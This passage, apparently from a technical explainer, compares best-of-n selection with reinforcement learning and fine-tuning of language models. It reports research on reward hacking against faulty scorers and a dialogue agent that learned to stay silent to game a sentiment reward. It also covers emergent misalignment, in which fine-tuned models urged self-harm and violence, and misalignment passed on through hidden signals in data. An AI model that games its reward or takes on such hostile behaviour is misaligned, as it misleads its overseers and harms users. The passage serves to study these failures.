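| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.009 |
| 16 | 14.6% | 1.6% | 0.13 |
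| 170 | 69.1% | 15.6% | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | −0.26 |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 95.0% | −0.90 |

At first, the extra draws mostly find excellent answers. Once these are common, more draws mostly find the answer that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking, and often connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same rise and fall in answer quality as common in best-of-n experiments.

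In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues work out how much a faulty scorer must cost. They measure the scorer's error, ε, as the root of the average squared difference between score and true quality over samples from the base model. For coverage they use *C*, the average density ratio of the target distribution over its own outputs. A target that always gives the excellent answer has *C* = 100. Whatever method a developer uses to choose among samples, there is a case in which it falls short of the target by at least

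$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

*C* appears here because an error on a rare output barely affects the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer that is off by 0.5 on the excellent answer and perfect elsewhere has a mean squared error of 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so ε is only 0.05. A developer who checked the scorer on ordinary samples would think it accurate. For these values the formula gives a worst-case loss of at least 0.125.

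For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is at most about *C*/*n* + ε√*n*, leaving out constants and logarithms. As *n* increases, *C*/*n* shrinks because more draws turn up good answers, but ε√*n* grows because they also turn up more of the scorer's mistakes. They also construct cases in which the loss grows as ε√*n*. Even with the best choice of *n*, the worst-case loss is proportional to ε<sup>2/3</sup> instead of ε, so making the scorer a thousand times more accurate would reduce this loss only a hundredfold.

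Best-of-n has this problem because *n* controls both how hard the program searches and how far it trusts the scorer. The researchers' alternative, a pessimistic form of rejection sampling, separates the two. Its target gives each output the density ratio

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *r̂*(*y*) is the score, β sets the degree of caution and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws a batch of outputs to estimate λ, then uses rejection sampling to pick one with the right probability. The density ratio rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under exponential tilting it rises exponentially, so a single very high score has much less effect. Drawing more samples brings the program closer to this target without making it trust the scorer more. With the right β, its loss matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

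They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, using the small model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest of four scorers, best-of-*n* lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic sampler raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two strongest scorers, both methods raised accuracy by 12–13%, and best-of-*n* did slightly better. The comparison somewhat favors the pessimistic sampler, because they chose the best β for it but kept *n* fixed at 8,192 for best-of-*n*. Their theory predicts that a well-chosen *n* is nearly optimal on problems like these, where an answer is either right or wrong.

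Block later revisited the question with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They object that squared error is an odd way to judge a scorer for best-of-n, because doubling all the scores changes the squared error but not which output is chosen. They instead measure how often the scorer ranks a pair of typical outputs in the wrong order. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* achieves the optimal win rate, and the pessimistic sampler can do arbitrarily worse than a new variant they propose. Both papers find that best-of-n goes wrong when *n* is too large.

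Choosing *n* well is difficult because the turning point depends on the scorer's errors, which the developer doesn't know and which vary between prompts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, and finds that larger *n* increasingly favors actions with overestimated scores. Soft best-of-n reduced this problem only modestly at *n* = 75. No single temperature was best both for completing tasks safely and for avoiding safety violations under every type of scorer error.

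### Why a KL penalty gives weaker protection

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a KL penalty to limit the damage from a faulty scorer. The penalty acts on the average logarithm of the density ratio, whereas best-of-n caps every ratio separately. The difference is large for rare outputs. Best-of-16 moves the distribution by at most 1.84 nats and raises the harmful answer to at most 1.6%. A training run limited to the same 1.84 nats could raise the harmful answer to about 36% if the whole shift went toward it.

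Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. Enormous errors are then rare, but not extremely rare. In their proof, they exploit such a scorer by choosing a very high score *t* and raising the chance of scoring above *t* to 10/*t*. This adds about 10 to the average score, however large *t* is.

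The KL divergence from the base model depends on how rare these scores were. Suppose the base model scores above *t* with probability 1/*t*², a heavy tail. With *t* = 10,000, the recipe raises that probability from 10<sup>−8</sup> to 0.001, and the divergence is about 0.01 nats. With *t* = 1,000,000, it is only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were *e*<sup>−t</sup>, a light tail, the same gain would require about 10 nats in both cases. So with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence. It behaves like the base model nearly all the time, so its true quality hardly improves.

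Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They find the same difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for a simple kind of selection that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors eventually bring average quality back down to the base model's. Selection can therefore fail in this way too, although a small *n* keeps it well away from that limit. In the example with *t* = 10,000, the recipe needs a density ratio of 100,000, while best-of-16 can't exceed a ratio of 16.

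The scorers they tested look light-tailed. They generated 16,000 texts with the chat model Llama 7B, and the scores from a 7-billion-parameter reward model followed a roughly normal distribution. They also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the current penalty, but the positive theorem requires scoring errors to be independent of quality, which real errors probably are not, and later scorers may have heavier tails.

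A different penalty could prevent the heavy-tailed failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large density ratios. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed Rényi budget keeps the average score bounded. The most extreme version of Rényi divergence depends only on the largest density ratio, so limiting it is the same as imposing the best-of-n cap.

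### When the base model is an imitator

A KL penalty also depends on the base model behaving like the people it imitates. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person acts and gives simpler ones more weight. Any such hypothesis has a variant that adds a clause such as "after some event that has never happened before, do whatever maximizes the reward". If the clause takes Δ bits to write, the variant starts with 2<sup>−Δ</sup> times the original's weight. Both make the same predictions until the event happens, so no amount of past data can separate them.

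When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of about 2<sup>−Δ</sup>, even if the person would never act that way. A reinforcement learning agent can switch to that behavior and keep it up for as long as it runs, and the switch adds only a one-time amount of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to its divergence from the imitator. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The cap on best-of-n is also relative to the imitator's predictions of what the person might do. A small *n* could raise the behavior's probability only to about *n* times 2<sup>−Δ</sup>, which is tiny if Δ is large.

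To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, with the open model Mixtral-8x7B as both the base model and the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were, and an empty reply scored 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of the budget early on, but after a few silences the base model itself was likely to stay silent, so continuing used little more. With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

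A penalty of 10 nats corresponds to something that happens about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen's group doubts that real teachers repeatedly ignore their students in even that many conversations, which suggests that the agent moved further from human behavior than from the model of it. The experiment supports the idea that training can lead an agent to adopt simple, inhuman patterns while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem, since Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and nothing in the conversation was unprecedented in the theorem's sense.

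As a remedy, the group proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

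### Is selection safer than reinforcement learning?

Researchers debated this question in December 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. In *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, Buck (2022) wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed no worse than filtering or prompting as a way to make a model useful. A commenter called davidad disagreed, noting that human raters often prefer a well-argued fabrication to "I don't know". Internet text that sounds well reasoned tends to be right more often, and a pretrained model preserves some of that correlation. In davidad's view, filtering keeps the correlation, whereas reinforcement learning can break it by teaching the model to sound right even when it is wrong.

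Another commenter, Erik Jenner, illustrated the point with two correlated quantities, which we can call persuasiveness and truth. Suppose both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The most persuasive of 1,000 samples will average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness and 1.62 above it in truth. But training might raise the persuasiveness of every output by the same 3.24 and leave truth unchanged.

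Buck replied to davidad that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims at a tilted version of the base distribution, which in general shouldn't be worse than best-of-n in this respect. Jenner's example supports this for ideal training. Shifting persuasiveness alone requires a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, while also shifting truth by 1.62 requires only 5.3, so the penalty favors keeping the correlation. The danger comes from training that doesn't reach the tilted distribution. Sam Marks gave an example in which the model can only adjust how much it relies on three fixed components, and ends up relying entirely on the persuasive one. Paul Christiano pointed out that this happens because such a model can't represent the tilted distribution.

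The commenter LawrenceC described a case that favors selection even over ideal training. A million ordinary sentences have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer mistakenly gives one adversarial sentence 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. A tilt would need a temperature of over 7,000 to return the adversarial sentence less than half the time. At that temperature, the best ordinary sentence becomes only about 1.4% more likely relative to the worst, so the tilt barely favors better sentences. Clipping the scores at 100 would solve the problem, but only if the developer knows that no genuine score should be higher.

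LawrenceC also pointed out that training can go much further than selection. Reinforcement learning regularly finds outputs 30 or more nats from the base model. To match that by selection, a developer would have to draw about *e*<sup>30</sup>, or 10<sup>13</sup>, samples for each reply, which nobody does. But LawrenceC added that best-of-10<sup>13</sup> is "not clearly safe either". Jenner accepted this and claimed more narrowly that, at equal strength, training might find a worse solution than selection with the same score. LawrenceC agreed.

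Buck also cited an experimental comparison by Gao and colleagues, in which the relationship between the scorer's rating and a better measure of quality was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning had moved much further from the base model to reach the same rating. *Take 13*, a forum post from the same debate, argues for training a model to produce text with a high but still common rating, much as a quantilizer would. It concedes that the highest-scoring behavior is the problem whichever method finds it.

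The harm cap gives selection an advantage only when *n* is small. At *n* = 16, the cap holds however the scorer fails, and a typical KL penalty provides no comparable guarantee. At *n* = 10<sup>13</sup>, it places no limit on any harm that the base model does more than once in ten trillion replies. Much of selection's safety therefore comes from the compute it requires, which keeps developers from using a very large *n*. Keeping the weights fixed does prevent one failure, in which training breaks a useful correlation that the base model had learned. But the cap limits good outputs as well as bad ones. If an answer appears once in a million samples, best-of-16 will almost never return it, even if it would solve the user's problem.

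## What changing the weights adds

Training can sometimes make a one-in-a-million answer common. It makes many small changes to the weights, each computed from one answer or a small batch of answers.

### Two kinds of update

A supervised update starts from a prompt *x* and an answer *y* that the developer supplies. The training algorithm works out how each weight affects the log-probability of that answer, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that raises it:

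$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer itself. A basic update is the same step multiplied by the difference between the answer's score and a baseline *b*, such as the average score:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Answers that score above the baseline become more likely, and answers that score below it become less likely.

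Suppose a toy model has only three adjustable numbers, the logits of an excellent, an ordinary and a harmful answer, and the step size is 1. A supervised update raises the logit of the demonstrated answer by one minus that answer's probability, and lowers each other logit by its own answer's probability. One supervised update on the excellent answer raises its probability from 1% to 6.8%. If the excellent answer scores 1, the ordinary one 0 and the harmful one −1, the average reinforcement-learning update raises that probability only from 1% to 1.02%, because 99 samples in 100 are not excellent. If the excellent answer started at a probability of one in a million, the supervised update would still raise its logit by almost 1, but the average reinforcement-learning update would raise the logit about 10,000 times less than it does when the probability starts at 1%.

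The supervised update also raises the probability of the harmful answer from 0.1% to 0.25%, although nobody trained on that answer. The update mostly makes the ordinary answer less likely, which makes both rare answers more likely.

### Storing a selection

Training can store the result of selection in the model's weights, so the selection doesn't have to be repeated for every query. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a selection's benefit training can build into a model. Their sampler targets the power distribution, which favors whole answers that already have a high probability. It writes 16 candidates in blocks of 64 tokens and weights them using probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model. When the candidates' weights become too uneven, it drops low-weight candidates and copies high-weight ones. A training update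 then raises the probability of each finished answer in proportion to its weight.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 250 math problems. The untrained model solved 66.8% with one answer per problem and 79.2% with the 16-candidate sampler, a gain of 12.4 points. After training, the model solved 78.4% with a single answer, which is 11.6 of those 12.4 points. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more. Training generated 9,600 answers, while the sampler generates 15 extra answers per query. After about 640 queries, training therefore requires less computation than the sampler, leaving aside the computation for the updates.

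The results may overstate the method's benefit, since this model improves under many training signals, even rewards unrelated to correctness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only about three points. Training also didn't fully reproduce the target distribution. In a run with a smaller model, the target exponent was 4, but the trained model's token probabilities matched an exponent of about 2 on its own answers and 1.2 on text that the original model wrote.

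Fine-tuning can store an exponential tilt in the model's weights too. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that fine-tuning on outputs sampled from the base model, each weighted by *e*<sup>r/β</sup>/*Z*, targets exactly the tilted distribution. In single runs with Qwen3-8B on grade-school math, this method took 6.8 hours and reached 90.7% accuracy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, took 45 hours and reached 90.0%.

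### Compounding

Once a model has learned one selection, the developer can select again from the trained model's outputs. If training reproduces the best-of-4 distribution exactly, a second round of best-of-4 returns the best of four winners, which is the best of 16 original draws. Ten such rounds amount to best-of-4<sup>10</sup>, so the density ratio can reach 1,048,576, although each round draws only four outputs per prompt. The cap on expected harm grows by the same factor. With a faulty scorer, ten rounds could raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to 65%. Tilts also compound, and Shu and colleagues show that *K* exact rounds at temperature β equal a single tilt at temperature β/*K*.

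Suppose the base model gives a certain kind of good answer once in 10,000 samples, and the developer has 10,000 training prompts. The first round of best-of-4 draws 40,000 outputs, of which about four are good. If the model learns perfectly from every round, the rate of good answers reaches 81% after seven rounds and 280,000 draws. To match that rate without training, the developer would need more than 16,000 draws for every reply. But to learn perfectly from the first round, the model must generalize from about four prompts to the other 9,996. With only 100 training prompts, there is a 96% chance that the first round produces no good answers for training to reinforce.

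Reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce a success that the model never samples. Shu and colleagues calculate the cost of such a gap. Suppose training confines the model to a stored set *S* of sampled outputs. The best it can do is to follow the ideal tilted distribution π<sub>β</sub> within *S*, rescaled to add up to one. The rescaling multiplies every probability by 1/π<sub>β</sub>(*S*), so the KL divergence from the ideal is the logarithm of that number. On the training objective, average score minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, the result falls short of the ideal by

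$$\beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_\beta(S)}$$

In the three-answer example at temperature 0.5, suppose the stored samples are all ordinary answers. The ideal tilt gives ordinary answers 93.0% of its probability, so the shortfall is 0.5 × log(1/0.930), or 0.036. The ideal total is 0.031, so a model confined to these samples scores slightly below zero at best, while the untrained base model scores 0.009. More passes over the same samples can't raise that limit. But a real network isn't strictly confined to its training outputs, and may produce a missing answer by generalizing from similar ones.

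Fresh samples help more than extra training passes over old ones. Shu and colleagues prove that, for the same total number of draws, sampling from successively updated models is more likely to find a high-scoring answer than taking every sample from the base model. The proof assumes that the base model gives that answer some probability and that each update reaches the exact tilt, even if the samples contained no success to learn from. In practice, GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base this way, 39% of the groups of 16 answers gave no signal.

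Scoring partial successes can avoid this problem, because training then doesn't depend on the whole answer appearing by chance. In the earlier example of a ten-step answer with a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right, a scorer that gives credit for each correct step lets training make the first step reliable, then the next.

Step-by-step selection can compound in the same way. With the same scorer, best-of-16 at each step gets all ten steps right 12.9% of the time, but the developer must repeat the 160 short draws for every query.

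### Information from outside

A supervised update works even with an answer the model would never have sampled. Li and Liu point out that the supervised loss doesn't specify where its answers come from. People may write them, or the developer may collect them from search programs, models with tools, or stronger models. A developer who already has a very rare answer can add it to the training data instead of searching for it by sampling. But if the demonstrations never show the desired behavior, the supervised loss doesn't help the model discover it.

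How much new ability a model gains from such data seems to vary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain the ability from scratch.

A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody intended. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. Fine-tuning had made this model misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful or hostile answers. The researchers discarded any sequence that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though a scorer that checked each sequence for harmful content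 would have found nothing to reject.

### How an update spreads to other prompts

The last layer of the network shows how training on one prompt changes the answers to others. This layer multiplies *h*, the list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far, by a matrix to get the logits. If we train on token *y*, the supervised update adds α(*e*<sub>y</sub> − *p*)*h*<sup>T</sup> to the matrix, where *p* lists the current token probabilities and *e*<sub>y</sub> is 1 for the trained token and 0 for all others. For a different text with list *h*′, the logits then change by

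$$\alpha\,(h \cdot h')\,(e_y - p)$$

The other text gets the same push toward token *y*, scaled by how similar the two lists are. Updates to earlier layers affect other text in more complicated ways.

This spillover is often useful. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained four models only on math questions, and the models' scores on a Python programming test rose by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

### Emergent misalignment

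Spillover can also be harmful. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get money fast, and called for the eradication of humanity.

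Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that cause misalignment outside the training topic. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no such misalignment, so the bad answers cause it, not the topic or fine-tuning in general.

Marks and colleagues explain the effect through personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes malicious characters more probable in all contexts. They cite a similar result in which a model trained to use archaic bird names answered as if it were the 19th century, even stating that the United States has 38 states. They also cite a 2025 study of GPT-4o in which Wang and colleagues found an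 internal feature that controls the misaligned behavior and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, which removes the evidence of malice, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned.

In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless developers, the commenter argued, so a model that stayed friendly after training on it would also have seemed to confirm the theory. A defender of the theory replied that the training examples look deliberate because the answers insert vulnerabilities for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed and asked for predictions made in advance.

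A simple measurement before training predicts which prompts will be affected. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the base model's internal activations on each of 822 user prompts lay from the average for the training data. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Grouping up to 20 prompts together and reporting the best layer of each network probably strengthened the correlation. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned the later answers will be.

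Li and colleagues think their results count against a general evil persona. When they instructed models to act evil instead of fine-tuning them, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut misalignment by about half. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when they should have fallen if both models shared an evil persona.

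Unlike distance, the persona theory explains why the answers turn malicious instead of merely careless. The best current explanation is probably a combination of the two, in which fine-tuning favors a certain kind of character, but mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause as contested, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that part of the effect may come from surface features of the datasets and from how researchers measure it.

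### Is a trained model still a conditioned predictor?

The persona theory is related to a broader claim about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). On this view, the trained model still predicts text from its pretraining distribution, but under an added condition, such as that the writer is a helpful assistant. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, named this claim the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judged it "plausible, but uncertain". They argue that if the hypothesis is false, developers have no reason to expect RLHF to avoid producing deceptive models.

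The hypothesis is always true in a trivial sense, because any model that gives every possible output a nonzero probability is a reweighting of any other such model. It is informative only if one fairly simple condition accounts for the answers to many prompts, including prompts outside the training data.

The mathematics of KL-penalized training offers some support. Suppose the score is the logarithm of a rater's probability that an answer is helpful. With β = 1, the tilt multiplies each answer's base probability by that probability and rescales, which is Bayes' rule. If the rater gives 90% to the excellent answer, 30% to the ordinary one and 1% to the harmful one, the excellent answer's probability rises from 1% to 2.9%. With β = 0.1, the tilt counts the same judgment ten times, and the excellent answer's probability rises to 99.8%. A reader of Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues' *Interactions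 with other approaches* asked whether real training, with its weak penalties, is like updating on 50 copies of every example.

Even if training always produces a conditioned predictor, developers may not know what it is conditioned on. Hubinger and colleagues note that rewarding helpfulness could select for text by a helpful AI or by one that pretends to be helpful. They also point out that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one rewarded way of answering and stop producing equally good alternatives, which exact conditioning would not cause.

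Marks and colleagues think the strict hypothesis is too strong for the evidence. Outside the chat format, a trained model often behaves like a pretrained one. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as a fragment of a notebook file. But they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water. In the model's continuations, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1%. The pretrained version typically produced each outcome about 50% of the time. A defender of the hypothesis could say that training had selected for stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer, but a hypothesis that allows such conditions is hard to refute.

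Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models told to act evil, and their results are also evidence against the strict version. An instruction in the prompt is literally a condition on the text that follows, but its effects didn't spread in the same pattern as the effects of training.

More reinforcement learning could weaken the hypothesis further. Marks and colleagues expect larger training runs to give models more opportunity to learn behavior from scratch. However, they saw no clear drop in the persona theory's predictive power during 2025, when such training grew substantially. A commenter on their theory expects heavy reinforcement learning to gradually distort the assistant persona until the model is no longer much like a text predictor.

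## Whether reinforcement learning reaches beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only what the model samples, so it may only make the base model's rare successes common. In that case, enough samples from the base model would include everything the trained model can do. Researchers have tested this mostly on math, code and puzzles, where a program can check each answer and the reward depends only on correctness.

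### The pass@k test

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, or 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>k</sup> if each is correct with probability *s*. Researchers don't know *s*, so they draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the correct ones, *c*, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of *k* samples that contain no correct answer. Averaging the result over many questions gives a benchmark score.

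Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large *k*, pass@*k* measures how many questions the model can solve at least once in many attempts. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model gets each of two questions right 5% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. At *k* = 100, however, the base model scores 99.4% and the trained model only 50.5%, because the trained model almost never solves the second question, even in 100 attempts.

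More tries also make a lucky guess more likely. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Blind guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right answer within 256 tries and is almost certain to hit it within 8,192.

A model may also be able to solve a question it has failed 256 times in a row, since its success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. When a question takes about as many samples to solve as the budget allows, chance alone can make it look as if only one of two models can solve it. If two models each solve a question once in 10,000 samples on average, there is about a 49% chance that exactly one of them solves it within 8,192 samples.

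### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on math, programming and visual reasoning. The math models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. On AIME problems, one trained model led by nearly 30 points with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

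Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. For each model, the researchers read the correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, those with accuracy below 5%. The base model had at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model did for 23 of its 25. The programming results showed the same pattern, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test case.

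Yue and colleagues found that the base models already gave a fairly high probability to the reasoning in the trained models' answers. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the base model's abilities, whereas training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones. Some sampling methods match reinforcement learning without training, which also suggests that reinforcement learning draws on abilities the base model already has.

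### Questions gained and lost

An average score can hide how many questions a model gained and lost. The October 2026 version of the study by Wu and colleagues tracks each question separately. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solves it within the allowed number of samples, and as lost if only the base model does. For the models below, that number ranged from 1,024 to 16,384 per question.

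| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

The ProRL models had unusually long reinforcement learning, with measures to keep their answers varied. ProRL-1.5B-v2 still lost 175 questions and gained only 48. Chance can't explain this gap, because it would produce about as many gains as losses if nothing had really changed. Chance could explain the 23 to 16 split in the last row, since a fair coin would split 39 questions at least that unevenly about a third of the time.

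Most of the benefit came on questions that both models could solve. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, a ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its base model 12%, yet both solved every puzzle with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model led 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the base model led 40% to 30% with 1,024. Training also produced real gains. Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside math, and on three types of puzzle an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

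A model can lose more questions as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 training steps, with 256 samples per question. On a set of olympiad problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same dataset of math problems. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning did better with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%), where the base model scored 63.2%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 28 Minerva questions that the base model missed and missed 18 that the base model solved. For the reinforcement learning model, those numbers were 12 and 34. Across six benchmarks,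 supervised fine-tuning never reduced the number of questions solved within 256 attempts, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four and raised it on two.

This comparison doesn't isolate the training objective. The supervised model learned from written solutions, which contain more information than a verdict of right or wrong, and that may be why it kept a broader range.

### Where solutions get lost

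Exact selection would not lose correct solutions. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 20% of the time and method B 2% of the time, both methods always lead to the right answer, and everything else fails. Keeping only the correct answers preserves the 10-to-1 ratio between the methods, so A rises to 91% and B to 9%.

Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can reduce B, even though B never fails. In a toy model with one logit for each option, the average update to an option's logit is proportional to

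$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the option's probability, *r*<sub>i</sub> its score and *r̄* the average score. A's logit at first rises ten times as fast as B's, because the model samples A ten times as often. As A comes to dominate, the average score approaches 1 and B gets almost no further push. If we follow these updates in small steps until only 1% of answers fail, A has risen to about 98.4% and B has fallen to about 0.6%.

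Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found a similar narrowing in real models and worked out where it happens. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution to a Countdown problem, so the researchers knew which ones a model was missing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. Between steps 50 and 275, accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of valid solutions that appeared in 320 samples fell from 34% to 11%. A second model showed the same trade-off, and changing the sampling temperature or the truncation cut-off didn't remove it.

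The trained model could often finish these missing solutions when given the first step. When the researchers supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate of correct solutions using that opening rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. They also tested 28 openings that the model had used successfully at step 50 but that never led to a solution in 320 samples at step 275. Given these openings, the step-275 model completed a solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% for the step-50 model. Training had made the model much less likely to start these solutions without making it worse at finishing them.

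First steps also became less varied after training in math models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. On one grade-school problem, the 7-billion-parameter base model worked backward from the final total in 10 of its 59 correct answers, while the trained model did so in none of its 64. Zhou and Li also gave trained models first calculations that only the base models had used. The trained models then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% of the time on harder ones. On longer problems, mistakes in later steps also caused failures.

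The model can still finish these solutions, so its failure to sample one doesn't show that training removed the ability needed for it. Averaging some of the 3-billion-parameter model's last layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share of solutions found by 37% without reducing accuracy.

Narrowing is also avoidable. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. Over the whole sequence, its pass@64 rose from 78% to 83%, while its first calculations stayed nearly as varied as after supervised fine-tuning.

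### New combinations of known skills

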